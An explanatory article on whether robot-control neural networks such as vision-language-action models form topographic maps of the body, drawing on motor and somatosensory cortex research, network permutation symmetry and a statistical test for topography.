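# Topographic maps of the body in learned robot controllers

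## What is a learned robot controller, and what is a topographic map?

A learned robot controller, which roboticists also call a policy, is a neural network that turns camera images and other sensor readings into motor commands. It learns to do this from recorded examples instead of hand-written rules. A topographic map is an arrangement, found in brains, in which neighbouring cells on a surface respond to similar things, such as neighbouring spots on the retina or neighbouring patches of skin.

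Suppose such a network slowly bends a robot arm's elbow from straight to a right angle, and thousands of its units, or artificial neurons, change their values during the movement. If the network had a topographic map of the arm, a patch of strong activity would move steadily across the units as the elbow bent. Without a map, the activity would depend on the angle just as reliably, but the units that became active at each moment could lie anywhere in the network.

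An observer cannot tell the two networks apart by watching the arm, because good control does not seem to require a map. Octopuses, for example, make highly skilled movements although the higher motor centres of their brains contain no map of the body. Finding out whether a controller has a map means examining the network inside it, which is easier if one knows what the parts are.

### One step of a controller

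The general-purpose robot controllers that researchers now study most are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction, often with readings from the robot's joints, and output actions. *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (2026) writes such a controller as π(Aₜ | oₜ, l, qₜ). Given the images oₜ at time t, the instruction l and the joint readings qₜ, the network π produces Aₜ, a "chunk" of several future actions. Builders usually start with a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web. They then train it by imitation, adjusting its weights to make the actions in a set of demonstrations more probable. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of training for a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence.

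MolmoBot is a convenient VLA to follow through a single step because its weights are open and researchers have since studied its internals closely. *MolmoB0T* (2026) trained it only on simulated demonstrations. Suppose it controls a Franka FR3, an arm with seven joints, and the instruction is to pick up a mug. A fixed camera views the whole workspace, and a second camera on the wrist moves with the gripper. A vision encoder cuts each picture into small squares, called patches, and converts every patch into a list of numbers, called a token. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that an image usually becomes a few hundred tokens. The words of the instruction also become tokens, so the pictures and text form one sequence.

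That sequence passes through the VLM backbone, the pretrained vision-language part of the controller. MolmoBot's backbone has 36 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between tokens, so the token for "mug" can pick up information from the patches where the mug appears.

A smaller network, the action expert, produces the movement. It also has 36 layers, and each takes input from the backbone layer at the same depth. It starts with sixteen tokens of random noise, one for each future action, and refines them by a method called flow matching. In Black and colleagues' version, the network is trained on mixtures τa + (1 − τ)ω of a demonstrated action a and noise ω, where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all action), and learns to predict the difference ω − a. In use, it subtracts a fraction of the predicted difference from the noise in each round until an action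 is left. MolmoBot uses ten rounds. The robot then carries out the first eight of the sixteen actions, at fifteen per second, before the procedure begins again, so the network receives new images about twice a second.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to π0.5 with a 4-billion-parameter backbone, an 860-million-parameter action expert and chunks of 50 actions. The older *OpenVLA* (2024) has no action expert. Its language model outputs each action as a string of seven tokens, as it would output words, and each token stands for one of 256 possible values.

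### Where the joint angles enter

Proprioception is the sensing of one's own posture and movement. In a robot it consists mainly of joint angles, which encoders in the joints measure directly. Controllers differ considerably in where they receive these angles, and this determines where a map of the body could form.

OpenVLA works from a single image, without joint readings or other proprioception (*VLM4VLA*, 2026). In MolmoBot, only the action expert receives the joint readings. Information flows from the backbone to the action expert but not back, so any information the backbone has about the arm's posture must come from the images. π0.5 converts the readings into text tokens and places them in the prompt, where the backbone processes them along with the instruction. π0.7 also feeds the readings to the backbone, but as continuous vectors, through a linear projection.

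In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the robot's state readings matter. They kept the design of π0.5 fixed and trained one version without state and five that received it by different routes. On 45 simulated kitchen tasks, the version without state succeeded 54.6% of the time. The other five scored between 55.7% and 57.7%, and the statistical interval for the gain excluded zero only for the text-prompt route. Three cameras, one of them on the wrist, apparently supply most of the information these tasks require. The comparison is a little indirect here because the state consisted of the poses of the gripper and the mobile base, without joint angles. When the team tested joint angles on longer tasks, success rose from 28.4% without state to 31.4% when the angles went to the action expert and 33.6% when they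 went to the backbone, though each figure comes from a single training run.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how the state's route into the network affects the backbone. Switching the state off changed the backbone's image tokens by about a fifth in the last six layers when the state was in the backbone's input, but did not change the backbone when the state was in the action expert's input. A body map found in a backbone of the MolmoBot type would therefore be something the network had worked out from images, whereas a map in the action expert could simply be a rearranged copy of the joint readings.

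### Joint angles are not hand position

An arm is commonly described by its joint angles or by its end-effector position, and a map of one is not necessarily a map of the other. The joint angles together make up the arm's body configuration, or posture, and determine where every part of the arm is. The end-effector position gives only the location of the working end, usually a gripper.

A flat arm with two links of 30 cm shows the difference. With a shoulder angle θ₁ and an elbow angle θ₂, the hand sits at

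x = 30 cos θ₁ + 30 cos(θ₁ + θ₂), y = 30 sin θ₁ + 30 sin(θ₁ + θ₂).

Set the shoulder to 0° and the elbow to 90°, and the hand is at (30, 30). Set the shoulder to 90° and the elbow to −90°, and the hand is at (30, 30) again, with the elbow on the other side. A seven-joint arm has even more freedom. The position and orientation of the gripper take up six numbers, which leaves one spare, so the elbow can swing while the gripper stays still. (People can do the same with a palm flat on a table.)

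Controllers also differ in whether they command joint angles or the pose of the gripper. OpenVLA outputs seven numbers that describe a change in the pose of the end effector, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). They do not correspond to the joints of a Franka arm, although it also has seven. π0.7 can output either kind of command, depending on a label in its prompt, and a separate numerical routine, inverse kinematics, converts gripper poses into joint angles. The choice may have little effect on the robot's success rate, and Zhao and colleagues call it secondary on the input side. But it matters a lot when looking for body maps. In the opening picture, the hand moves whenever the elbow bends, so a unit that follows the height of the hand could be mistaken for one that follows the elbow. Swinging the elbow while keeping the gripper still would distinguish them.

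### Terms for looking inside

A layer is one stage of processing, and a unit is one artificial neuron, or one coordinate of a layer's output. In a VLA, you can picture a layer's output as a table with one row per token and one column per unit. In π0.5, each row has 2,048 entries in the backbone and 1,024 in the action expert. Activation space has one axis per unit, so each row of the table is a point in it.

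Tuning is the way a unit's response depends on some variable. For example, a unit might respond most strongly when the elbow is at 60° and not respond below 40° or above 80°. Many units have no such simple preference and respond to combinations of variables.

A linear probe is a function Wa + b that a researcher fits to predict a known quantity from the activations a. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a probe on MolmoBot's backbone explained 92% of the variation in the gripper's position (R² = 0.92) in simulated houses left out of the probe's training. The backbone receives no joint readings, so the result shows that images alone can supply this part of the arm's state, but not whether the controller uses it.

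Researchers address that gap by steering, which means changing the activations while the controller runs and observing how the robot's behavior changes. They typically add a vector δ to the activations (h ← h + δ). *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) uses steering vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large set of candidate directions.

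### What makes a map topographic

The visual system is the simplest case. Light falls on the retina, a sheet of cells at the back of the eye. Nerve fibres carry the signals to a relay station in the thalamus and from there to the primary visual cortex. The fibres keep their order, so adjacent spots on the retina drive adjacent neurons in both places. Damage to one patch of this cortex therefore leaves a person blind in one part of the visual field.

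A topographic map is an arrangement of cells on a surface in which cells close together respond most strongly to similar values of some variable. The variable can be something other than a location. In the auditory cortex, it is the frequency of a sound, which runs from low to high along the surface. In a map of the body, it is the part of the skin or musculature, an arrangement that anatomists call somatotopy. A map can give some values far more room than others and still keep them in order.

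### Three meanings of "spatially organised"

The internal "spatial organisation" of a robot controller can mean order across a sheet of units, shape in activation space, or order across image patches. Only the first is a topographic map in the anatomical sense.

Suppose a toy network has a row of 91 units, numbered 0 to 90, and unit k responds most strongly when the elbow is at k degrees, with its response fading to nothing ten degrees to either side. As the elbow bends from 0° to 90°, a bump of activity travels along the row, so the row is a topographic map of the elbow. If the units are then shuffled, each keeping its connections, the map is lost because neighboring units no longer respond to similar angles. Yet the network computes exactly what it did before, and a linear probe with its weights shuffled to match reads the angle with the same error. The states also trace the same curve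 in activation space, because shuffling only renames the axes and leaves every distance between states unchanged. A successful probe or a well-formed curve is therefore not evidence of a map across units, and whether posture is laid out in order must be tested separately from whether it is readable.

Activations can also form a shape when there are almost no units to put in order. If one unit responds as the cosine of an angle and another as the sine, their joint activity traces a perfect arc as the angle changes. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* found a shape of this sort in a real controller. As a simulated wrist turned through its whole range, the activations in MolmoBot's action expert followed an open arc. The arc is made of points in activation space and doesn't show how the units are arranged. In an ordinary layer, units have index numbers but no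 positions, so unit 12 is no closer to unit 13 than to unit 700.

Image patches do have positions, since each patch token comes from a known row and column of the picture. The opening image of a sliding patch of activity can therefore mislead. As the elbow bends, the arm moves across the fixed camera's view, and signals tied to the arm may well move across the grid of patch tokens with it. These signals would be ordered, much as visual cortex keeps the order of the retina, but the layout would come from the camera. If the camera shifts, the same posture lands on different patches. In the wrist camera's picture, the gripper hardly moves, whatever the elbow does.

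This inherited order holds for some signals but not others. In MolmoBot's backbone, a single readout applied to every patch token could detect whether that patch showed an object the instruction did not name. Contact between the gripper and the target, however, could be read from patches all over the image, including those far from the fingers. The same researchers also tried to read from the backbone a map of the table marking the area the target occupied. This map was no more accurate than one they computed from the target's three true coordinates, and they concluded that the backbone encodes the target's position but not a map of the workspace.

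## How orderly are the maps of the body in the brain?

The cerebral cortex is a folded sheet a few millimetres thick, so its cells have physical neighbours, unlike the units of an ordinary network layer. The two strips most relevant here are the primary motor cortex (M1) and the primary somatosensory cortex (S1), which lie on either side of the central sulcus, a groove that runs down the side of the brain. M1, in front of the groove, sends commands towards the muscles. S1, behind it, receives touch and proprioception. Each strip maps the opposite side of the body, with the leg at the top, the arm and hand below it, and the face at the bottom.

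This degree of order is well established. Within the arm area the order is much weaker, and nobody has yet clearly shown that the cortex arranges postures, as opposed to body parts, in order.

### The homunculus

The familiar picture of the map comes from the surgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Edwin Boldrey, who published it in 1937. Between 1928 and 1936, Penfield operated on 126 patients who were awake under local anaesthetic. He passed current into points on the exposed cortex and noted which part of the body moved or where the patient reported a sensation. Boldrey turned the notes, photographs and sketches into 170 summary maps. They then condensed these into a homunculus, a human figure stretched along the cortex, with a huge hand and mouth and a small trunk.

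Catani (2017), in *A little man of some importance*, went back to the original data and found that the drawing's biggest omission is overlap. When Catani overlaid the sensory maps for different body parts, some places near the central sulcus belonged to four or more parts, and one overlapping combination was mouth, arm and hand. Penfield and Boldrey had also pooled their patients' data without allowing for the strength of the current or the number of stimulations per person, so a few outlying points could stretch a region. They scaled the figure by the length of each region along the sulcus, although textbooks later presented it as a picture of area. When the figure is redrawn by area, the arm is much larger and closer in size to the hand.

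Individual patients rarely show the tidy sequence. According to Catani, stimulating widely separated points often moves the same body part, sometimes with points that move another part in between. Penfield knew the figure was rough and later called it "an aid to memory". Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023) quote this remark in their revision of the map, *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*.

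The coarse order has held up, though. Charles Sherrington and a colleague saw it in apes twenty years before Penfield, and the evidence for it does not come only from electrical stimulation. Higo, Kunori and Murata (2016), in *Neural Activity during Voluntary Movements in Each Body Representation*, mapped the motor cortex of macaques with weak currents, then recorded from neurons at the same sites while the animals reached for food. The neurons' activity generally matched the movements of the body part mapped to their site.

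### Muscles overlap within the arm

*Towards a circuit mechanism for movement tuning in motor cortex* (Harrison and Murphy, 2013) reviews evidence that the cortical cells driving a single motor neuron in the spinal cord sit in several scattered colonies, and that one cortical cell can excite or suppress several muscles. This is evidence against a tidier scheme suggested by early experiments with fine electrodes, in which each small column of motor cortex controls one muscle.

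Cheney, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Distribution of Cortical Output Zones Affecting Combinations of Forelimb Muscles*, measured how fine-grained this arrangement is in macaques. Most mapping studies use rapid bursts of current because a single weak pulse does not produce a visible movement, but bursts can also recruit cells elsewhere. Cheney and colleagues instead delivered single pulses of 5 to 10 microamperes, fifteen a second, while a monkey held its wrist against a load. They recorded the activity of twelve forearm muscles and averaged it over hundreds of pulses to detect effects too small to see in any one trial.

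Sites within roughly 0.8 mm of each other affected the same combination of muscles, while sites farther apart affected different combinations. The sites that affected any one muscle were spread over a region of about 5 by 4 mm. A wrist muscle is therefore represented at many places across the arm area, in different combinations with other muscles. In two of three monkeys, the cells for bending and straightening the wrist and fingers were thoroughly intermingled. Cheney and colleagues call this arrangement a mosaic.

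Even here, there is some order on average. *Rapid Multimuscle Cortical Mapping of the Upper Limb* reports maps of eight arm and hand muscles in people, and the centres of the eight territories fell in the classical sequence. Centres can fall in sequence even when the territories are nearly the same. For example, two strips of cortex 5 mm long whose centres lie 1 mm apart along their length would share 4 mm.

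### Maps of actions

The motor cortex may be organised by movement rather than by muscle. In 2002 Michael Graziano and colleagues stimulated the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys for 500 milliseconds at a time, about as long as a natural reach. Earlier researchers had mostly used bursts of under 50 milliseconds. *A hybrid biological neural network model for solving problems in cognitive planning* summarises their finding that stimulating one site typically moved the body smoothly to a particular end posture, whatever posture the monkey started from. Different sites led to different end postures, and the movement stopped when the current did. Some of the movements resembled natural monkey behaviour, such as bringing the hand to the mouth while the jaw opens, reaching, grasping, climbing, or shielding the body.

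Graziano proposed that motor cortex is arranged, at least partly, by the actions in an animal's repertoire, an arrangement now known as an action map. It is easy to read this as a map of posture, because each site in the cortex has its own end posture.

There are two main reasons for caution. First, the current may spread. The neuroscientist Peter Strick suggested that strong, long trains of pulses activate cortex well beyond the electrode, and Cheney and colleagues note that repeated pulses at many sites activated muscles that single pulses had no effect on or even inhibited. Second, the limb's mechanics could produce a constant end posture without the cortex encoding it. If any fixed set of muscles stays active for long enough, the limb will come to rest where their pull balances gravity.

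*Motor cortex outputs evoked by long-duration microstimulation encode synergistic muscle activation patterns* (Capaday, 2022) tested both ideas in anaesthetised cats. Trains of 50 and 500 milliseconds activated the same muscles in nearly the same proportions (an average correlation of 0.88), so the longer train did not seem to bring in new ones. At four sites, Capaday also applied a drug that blocks local inhibition and makes the neurons there fire in spontaneous bursts. The muscle pattern was again almost the same, which is hard to explain if the pattern comes from stray current.

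There is more evidence for the mechanical objection. When Capaday placed the paw in different starting positions, it finished on average about a centimetre from its usual end point, as Graziano's work would predict. But the paw often set off in the wrong direction or doubled back, and from a high starting position it first dropped. Capaday concludes that a site specifies a pattern of muscle activity rather than a controlled path, which would make the shared end posture a by-product.

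The muscle patterns that stimulation evokes may still be natural. Overduin, d'Avella and colleagues (2014) found that groups of muscles activated together by stimulation also work together in ordinary movement (*Muscle synergies evoked by microstimulation are preferentially encoded during behavior*). Chehade and Gharbawie (2023) imaged the cortex of macaques as they reached and grasped (*Motor actions are spatially organized in motor and dorsal premotor cortex*). Activity was concentrated in patches that covered less than 40% of the forelimb areas, and its time course differed between the arm and hand zones.

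St-Arnault, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct hindlimb motor cortex subregions encode forward and backward hindlimb movements*, measured an action map of the hind leg in the motor cortex of eight anaesthetised rats. They stimulated 501 sites, and 227 of them moved the leg. Most of the responding cortex produced one of two movements. In "Advance", the hip and ankle bend together and the leg swings forward. In "Elevation", the hip and knee bend to lift the leg, and then the hip straightens and carries it slightly back. Advance sites lay towards the front and the midline, Elevation sites lay towards the back and the side, and the two groups overlapped mainly at their borders.

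The team then scored each movement by how much the ankle bent relative to the knee. Position on the cortex accounted for 45% of the variation in this score (r² = 0.45). Two adjoining zones are a safer interpretation than a gradient, because two separate clusters would give a similar figure even with no gradual change inside either of them.

Five more rats received brief bursts of stimulation while walking on a treadmill. Stimulating either zone raised the foot higher than in a normal step, and the Advance zone moved it forward while the Elevation zone moved it back. This is good evidence that the zones can shape movement during walking. It is weaker evidence about muscles, because the team did not record muscle activity during the mapping. Longer trains moved more joints at the two sites where the team varied the duration, which seems to conflict with Capaday's results in cats. A longer contraction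 might move more joints without recruiting more muscles, but muscle recordings would be needed to tell.

### Regions between the foot, hand and mouth

Gordon and colleagues revised the map at a larger scale. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, to scan a few people for many hours each instead of many people briefly. While a person lies still, activity in some regions rises and falls together, which shows that those regions work as a network.

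Gordon and colleagues found the expected foot, hand and mouth regions along the strip of M1, as well as three regions between and below them that the homunculus does not include. These three regions were strongly linked to one another and to a network involved in planning and controlling actions. Tensing the abdomen or raising an eyebrow activated more than one of them at once, and they were more active while people planned a hand or foot movement than while they made it. Gordon and colleagues named the system the somato-cognitive action network. They propose that it prepares the whole body for action, while the foot, hand and mouth regions handle fine, isolated movements. They also suggest that it may be the human counterpart of the sites where Graziano evoked whole actions.

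The evidence for the three regions is strong because they appeared in all seven heavily scanned adults and in averages over thousands of people from other projects. Their function is less certain because the tests of movement and planning involved only two people. Sadiq and Waugh (2026), in *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network*, have since reported that the network is 3.4 times as active when a cue signals an upcoming movement as during the movement, which fits a role in preparation.

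Those same two people also made 25 different movements in the scanner. Elbow and shoulder movements each produced two peaks of activity, one above the hand region and one below it. The order down the strip is shoulder, elbow, wrist, fingers, wrist, elbow, shoulder, so the body parts form rings around the fingers instead of a line. The map is still topographic, because neighbours on the sheet are neighbours on the body, but a search for one continuous run from shoulder to fingertip would miss it.

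### Recording the arm at 0.4 mm

Each fMRI measurement in that study covers a cube of tissue 2.4 mm on a side, so the overlap between body parts might have been just blur. *Microscale organization and separability of upper extremity representations* (Borges, Qureshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with much finer recordings. The team placed a thin film, 1.2 cm square with 1,024 electrodes 0.4 mm apart, on the cortex of 11 patients who were awake during surgery for Parkinson's disease or tremor. The film records activity without stimulating the cortex, which avoids the problem of spreading current. The team measured fast electrical activity, between 80 and 200 cycles a second, while patients moved one joint at a time or made the hand shapes of rock, paper, scissors.

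Four patients gave usable maps of single joints, three from M1 and one from S1. The overlap was real. In the M1 of one patient, moving the thumb activated 3.4 mm² of cortex, the ring finger 6.0, the elbow 36.2 and the shoulder 41.0, and the smaller areas lay largely inside the bigger ones. Borges and colleagues measured the overlap of two areas A and B with the Dice coefficient,

D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

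which is 0 when they share nothing and 1 when they coincide. It came to 0.88 for the ring and index fingers, 0.72 for the wrist and forearm, and 0.93 for the elbow and shoulder. In the patient with S1 recordings, the last two figures were 0.62 and 0.91. Low values need care in a nested layout: if the thumb's area lay entirely within the shoulder's, D would still be only 0.15, because the areas differ so much in size.

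Overlapping areas can still carry different patterns of activity. The patterns for the fingers resembled one another, and the shoulder's was the most distinct. To measure how distinct the patterns for hand shapes were, the team trained a classifier to identify the movement from the recording. With four possible movements, it was right 50 to 53% of the time in three patients (chance is 25%). With six, it was right 50% of the time in one patient and 23% in another (chance is 17%). Single joints had too few trials for the same test, so it remains unknown how well an elbow movement can be told from a wrist movement at this scale.

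Borges and colleagues describe the arm as a set of nested territories, each enclosing those of the joints further out. Part of that nesting may come from signal strength. Stronger activity spread over more electrodes, so a big shoulder movement might cover more cortex just because it produces a bigger signal. But signal strength alone does not explain why, towards the hand region, responses to the shoulder, arm and wrist shrank while responses to hand shapes grew. This pattern is broadly compatible with Gordon and colleagues' rings, which come from colouring each point by the movement that gave the strongest response and so hide the weaker responses.

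### Is posture mapped?

All of this concerns which part of the body a patch of cortex serves. A map of posture would also need order within each part's area. For example, cells that respond most strongly to similar elbow angles would lie side by side.

In the somatosensory cortex, area 3a, deep in the central sulcus, is the main cortical target for signals from the muscles. Area 2, further back, combines these signals with touch. *Functional Connectivity Between Human Motor and Somatosensory Areas* summarises what is known of area 3a in macaques. The area contains a complete map of the body, again organised by body part, but the map is less precise than the neighbouring one for touch, and most body parts appear in more than one place.

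The evidence for area 2 is about what its neurons encode. Chowdhury, Glaser and Miller (2020), in *Area 2 of primary somatosensory cortex encodes kinematics of the whole arm*, found that its activity in monkeys reflects the movement of the whole arm and not only the hand. But when a monkey's arm is held still, the firing of somatosensory neurons follows the position of the hand more closely than the joint angles, according to a summary in Alonso, Scheer and colleagues (2023), *Peripersonal encoding of forelimb proprioception in the mouse somatosensory cortex*. It is therefore unresolved whether the brain represents the arm by joint angles or by hand position, a difference that matters a lot for a robot arm, and it is hard to look for a map without knowing which variable should be on it.

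*Mouse sensorimotor cortex reflects complex kinematic details during reaching and grasping* reports that linear decoders recovered the angles of both near and far foreleg joints from M1 and S1 about equally well. Like the linear probes used on robot controllers, these decoders do not show how the neurons are arranged.

Alonso and colleagues came closer to testing layout directly. They trained mice to hold a small handle while a robot moved the paw 7 mm out in one of eight directions and then back, and they watched individual neurons in S1 through a microscope. Of 238 responsive cells, 226 were tuned to direction. The return movement helped separate direction from position, because a paw going left from the centre and a paw coming back from the right move in the same direction through different places. Most neurons preferred the same direction on the way out and the way back, so they were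 responding to movement rather than position. The imaged cells spanned the foreleg area from front to back, and the team saw no obvious arrangement of preferred directions across it.

This is only limited evidence against a posture map in mice, because the movements were passive, the cells came from the upper layers of the cortex, and a few of them kept responding while the paw was held still. In monkeys, several groups have reported clusters of motor neurons that prefer similar directions. Harrison and Murphy judge that motor maps, as measured so far, are coarser than sensory ones.

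The closest result to an orderly map of posture comes from people. *A synergy-based hand control is encoded in human motor cortical areas* used fMRI to study hand postures as mixtures of a few synergies, which are combinations of joints that tend to move together. It reports that the synergies are arranged topographically on both sides of the central sulcus. Synergies are closely related to posture, but each fMRI measurement pools a great many neurons, and a map of which synergy dominates where differs from a map on which one joint's angle changes step by step. *Predicting proprioceptive cortical anatomy and neural coding with topographic autoencoders* (Grogan, Blum and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that predicts a patchy map of movement directions, but it describes even how the somatosensory cortex represents the pose of a limb as unclear.

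### Why brains have maps at all

The computation works without a map, as the shuffled row of elbow units showed, and *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* makes the same point for a model of the cortex. So the usual explanations for maps involve the resources needed to build a brain, how it grows, or how experience shapes it.

The most popular explanation is that placing cells that communicate close together shortens the nerve fibres between them. Fibres take up space and energy, and long ones are slow. The nematode worm provides some support for this, since its clusters of nerve cells have a layout with less total wiring than any of 40 million alternatives, as *Network architectures supporting learnability* recounts. But brains do not reduce wiring to the minimum. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* compared several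 nervous systems with rewired versions, and in every case an algorithm found a way to use less wiring, although the resulting networks had a simpler structure. *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections* argues that long connections are worth having because they reduce the number of steps between distant regions. Saving wiring seems to be one reason related cells sit close together, but other needs limit how far brains can save it.

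The same pressure might explain why the arm area is so jumbled. Muscles of the shoulder, wrist and fingers work together in nearly every reach, so mixing them could take less wiring than keeping them apart. *Hodological patterning as an organizing principle in vertebrate motor circuitry* mentions a similar idea, that the overlap helps to coordinate joints. In a related account, Graziano and Tyson Aflalo proposed in 2006 that motor cortex has to fit body parts, actions and locations in space onto one flat sheet, which cannot keep neighbours together in all three at once. These ideas fit the data well, but they were proposed after most of the data had been collected. Training artificial networks with a penalty on wiring is one way to test them.

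Growth must also shape the maps, because a brain has to assemble itself before it can be efficient. In one family of models, cells that fire together strengthen their connections, and a map emerges from the correlations in their input. *On the Origin of the Functional Architecture of the Cortex* concludes that these models explain how unusual early experience alters the maps in visual cortex. It is much less certain that they explain how the maps first form, partly because recordings from young animals lack the correlations that some of the models require. There is little developmental evidence for maps of the body. Gordon and colleagues looked at one child at each of three ages, and could not find their three extra regions in a newborn, saw them in an 11-month-old and found them nearly adult in a nine-year-old. They also found the regions in a person whose strokes around the time of birth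 had destroyed much of M1, which suggests that the layout is robust to the loss of cortex.

Experience changes how much cortex each body part gets. *Cortical Plasticity during Motor Learning and Recovery after Ischemic Stroke* (Hosp and Luft, 2011) reviews studies in which rats that learned to pick up food pellets gained cortex for the digits and wrist and lost it for the upper foreleg. Monkeys showed a similar gain for the fingers, which reversed when training switched to the wrist. Rats that only pressed a lever showed no change, so movement alone was not enough. These studies are strong evidence that learning changes the borders of an existing map, but they do not explain why neighbouring parts of the map are alike in the first place. The enlarged map also does not seem to store the skill. It appeared only after the rats' performance had levelled off, and eight days after training stopped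 it had shrunk back to its old size, although the rats could still do the task.

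## What would count as a body map inside an artificial network?

An ordinary artificial network lacks the pressures that seem to give brains their maps. A connection from unit 7 to unit 700 requires no more resources than one from unit 7 to unit 8, and the network does not have to grow. The units of most layers also have no positions, so anyone looking for a body map must first decide which units count as neighbours.

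### Why unit 7 is not next to unit 8

The simplest case is a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every input. For an input x, the hidden units take the values s(W₁x), where W₁ is the matrix of their incoming weights and s is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. A second matrix, W₂, turns these values into the output.

Now put the hidden units in a different order. A permutation matrix P, made of 0s and 1s, reorders the rows of W₁, and its transpose Pᵀ reorders the columns of W₂ to match. The new network computes

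W₂Pᵀ s(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP s(W₁x) = W₂ s(W₁x).

The first step holds because s acts on each unit separately, so reordering before or after it gives the same result. The second holds because Pᵀ undoes P. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) uses this identity as its introductory example of a change to the weights that leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 20 units has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ equivalent orderings. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues show in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) that the identity also applies to the feed-forward part of each transformer layer, which has the same two-matrix form.

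Training does not favour any of these orderings. The starting weights are usually independent random draws from one distribution, and the training loss depends only on the output. An optimiser could in principle treat some orderings differently, but Adam, the usual choice, does not, because it scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's own gradient, regardless of its index. Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that reordering the coordinates therefore just reorders Adam's updates. This makes every ordering of the trained units equally probable. If units tuned to successive elbow angles appeared in sequence, either it would be a coincidence or someone would have imposed the order.

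Designers impose some order on a network's inputs and outputs, where reordering would change the function. For example, a controller may receive seven joint readings in body order, from the base of the arm to the wrist. These inputs form a map in a trivial sense, but the first fully connected layer mixes the readings.

### The residual stream is freer still

Each layer of a transformer reads from a running vector for every token, called the residual stream, and adds its result back to it. The coordinates of this vector are not individually distinguished by the architecture, unlike feed-forward units, where the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Layers read and write the stream through matrices, so one could rotate the whole space, build the opposite rotation into the matrices, and get the same function, even though each new coordinate would be a mixture of the old ones.

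A model's normalisation step, which rescales the vector before each layer, determines how freely the vector's coordinates can be changed without changing the model's function. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, analyses a common version that also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. With the gains left in place, only reordering coordinates and flipping their signs preserve the function, so coordinate 17 in one model can be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes the same function. If the gains are folded into the neighbouring matrices, any rotation also preserves the function.

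Separately trained models seem to use differently rotated internal coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of a small language model, Pythia-70m, trained from different random starts. The rotation that best aligned one copy's residual stream with another's was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. Pythia-70m is far smaller than the backbone of a vision-language-action model, so this result is only suggestive for robot controllers.

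Individual coordinates do sometimes stand out, however. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a language model reached extreme values. Rotating a variant of the model after training barely changed its loss, so its performance did not depend on those particular axes. They suspected the Adam optimizer, and a follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, found that the special coordinates disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced it. This effect does not support the idea of a map, because Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes but not on their order. Adam can therefore make single coordinates stand out without making neighbouring ones alike.

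### Layers that inherit a layout

A unit's position is meaningful in layers that preserve the layout of an image. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a two-dimensional grid of responses called a channel. Neighbouring responses in a channel come from adjacent parts of the image. The channels have no order, and *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) notes that one can permute them like ordinary units.

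The layout within a channel reflects the camera's view, not the body, as with the image patches of a VLA. A fair test for a body map would therefore hold the posture fixed and move the camera.

### A test for order

Where units do have positions, neuroscience offers a ready-made test. Yarrow, Razak and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting and Quantifying Topography in Neural Maps*, set out to replace judgement by eye, which depends heavily on how a map is drawn. Their simplest measure carries over to a controller in four steps:

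1. Fix the position of every unit, and calculate the distance dᵢⱼ between units i and j.
2. Put the arm in many postures, varying the joints independently, and find the posture to which each unit responds most. The tuning distance tᵢⱼ is the difference between the preferred postures of i and j.
3. Correlate the two distances over all pairs of units:

   r = Σ(dᵢⱼ − d̄)(tᵢⱼ − t̄) / √[Σ(dᵢⱼ − d̄)² · Σ(tᵢⱼ − t̄)²]

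4. Shuffle the preferred postures among the positions many times and recalculate r. The p-value is the share of shuffles that come out at least as ordered as the real arrangement.

The shuffles form the null model, which gives the values of r expected when position and tuning are unrelated. They rearrange the units without changing their tuning, so they test for order separately from readability.

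A real map can have a modest r. Yarrow and colleagues obtained 0.34 (p < 0.0001) over 205 neurons in the auditory cortex of eight bats, where a map of sound frequency is well established. The measure works best for broad gradients. For small, patchy maps, alternatives such as path length, which adds up the differences in tuning between immediate neighbours on the sheet, worked better in their simulations. The arm area of motor cortex is patchy and, in people, has the shoulder and elbow on both sides of the fingers, so a search modelled on cortex should use a local measure as well as a global one.

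### Nine units and a two-joint arm

Take the flat arm with two 30 cm links again, and give it nine units. Each unit prefers one combination of a shoulder angle and an elbow angle, both chosen from 0°, 45° and 90°. Place them on a 3 by 3 grid so that the preferred shoulder angle rises from row to row and the preferred elbow angle from column to column:

| | Elbow 0° | Elbow 45° | Elbow 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
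| **Shoulder 0°** | unit 1 | unit 2 | unit 3 |
| **Shoulder 45°** | unit 4 | unit 5 | unit 6 |
| **Shoulder 90°** | unit 7 | unit 8 | unit 9 |

Units 1 and 2 are one step apart on the grid, and their preferred postures differ by 45°. Units 1 and 9 are 2.83 steps apart, and their preferred postures differ by 127°. The ratio of posture difference to grid distance is the same for all 36 pairs of units, so r = 1.00. Only eight of the 362,880 possible arrangements (this one and its rotations and mirror images) give a correlation this high, so p = 0.00002.

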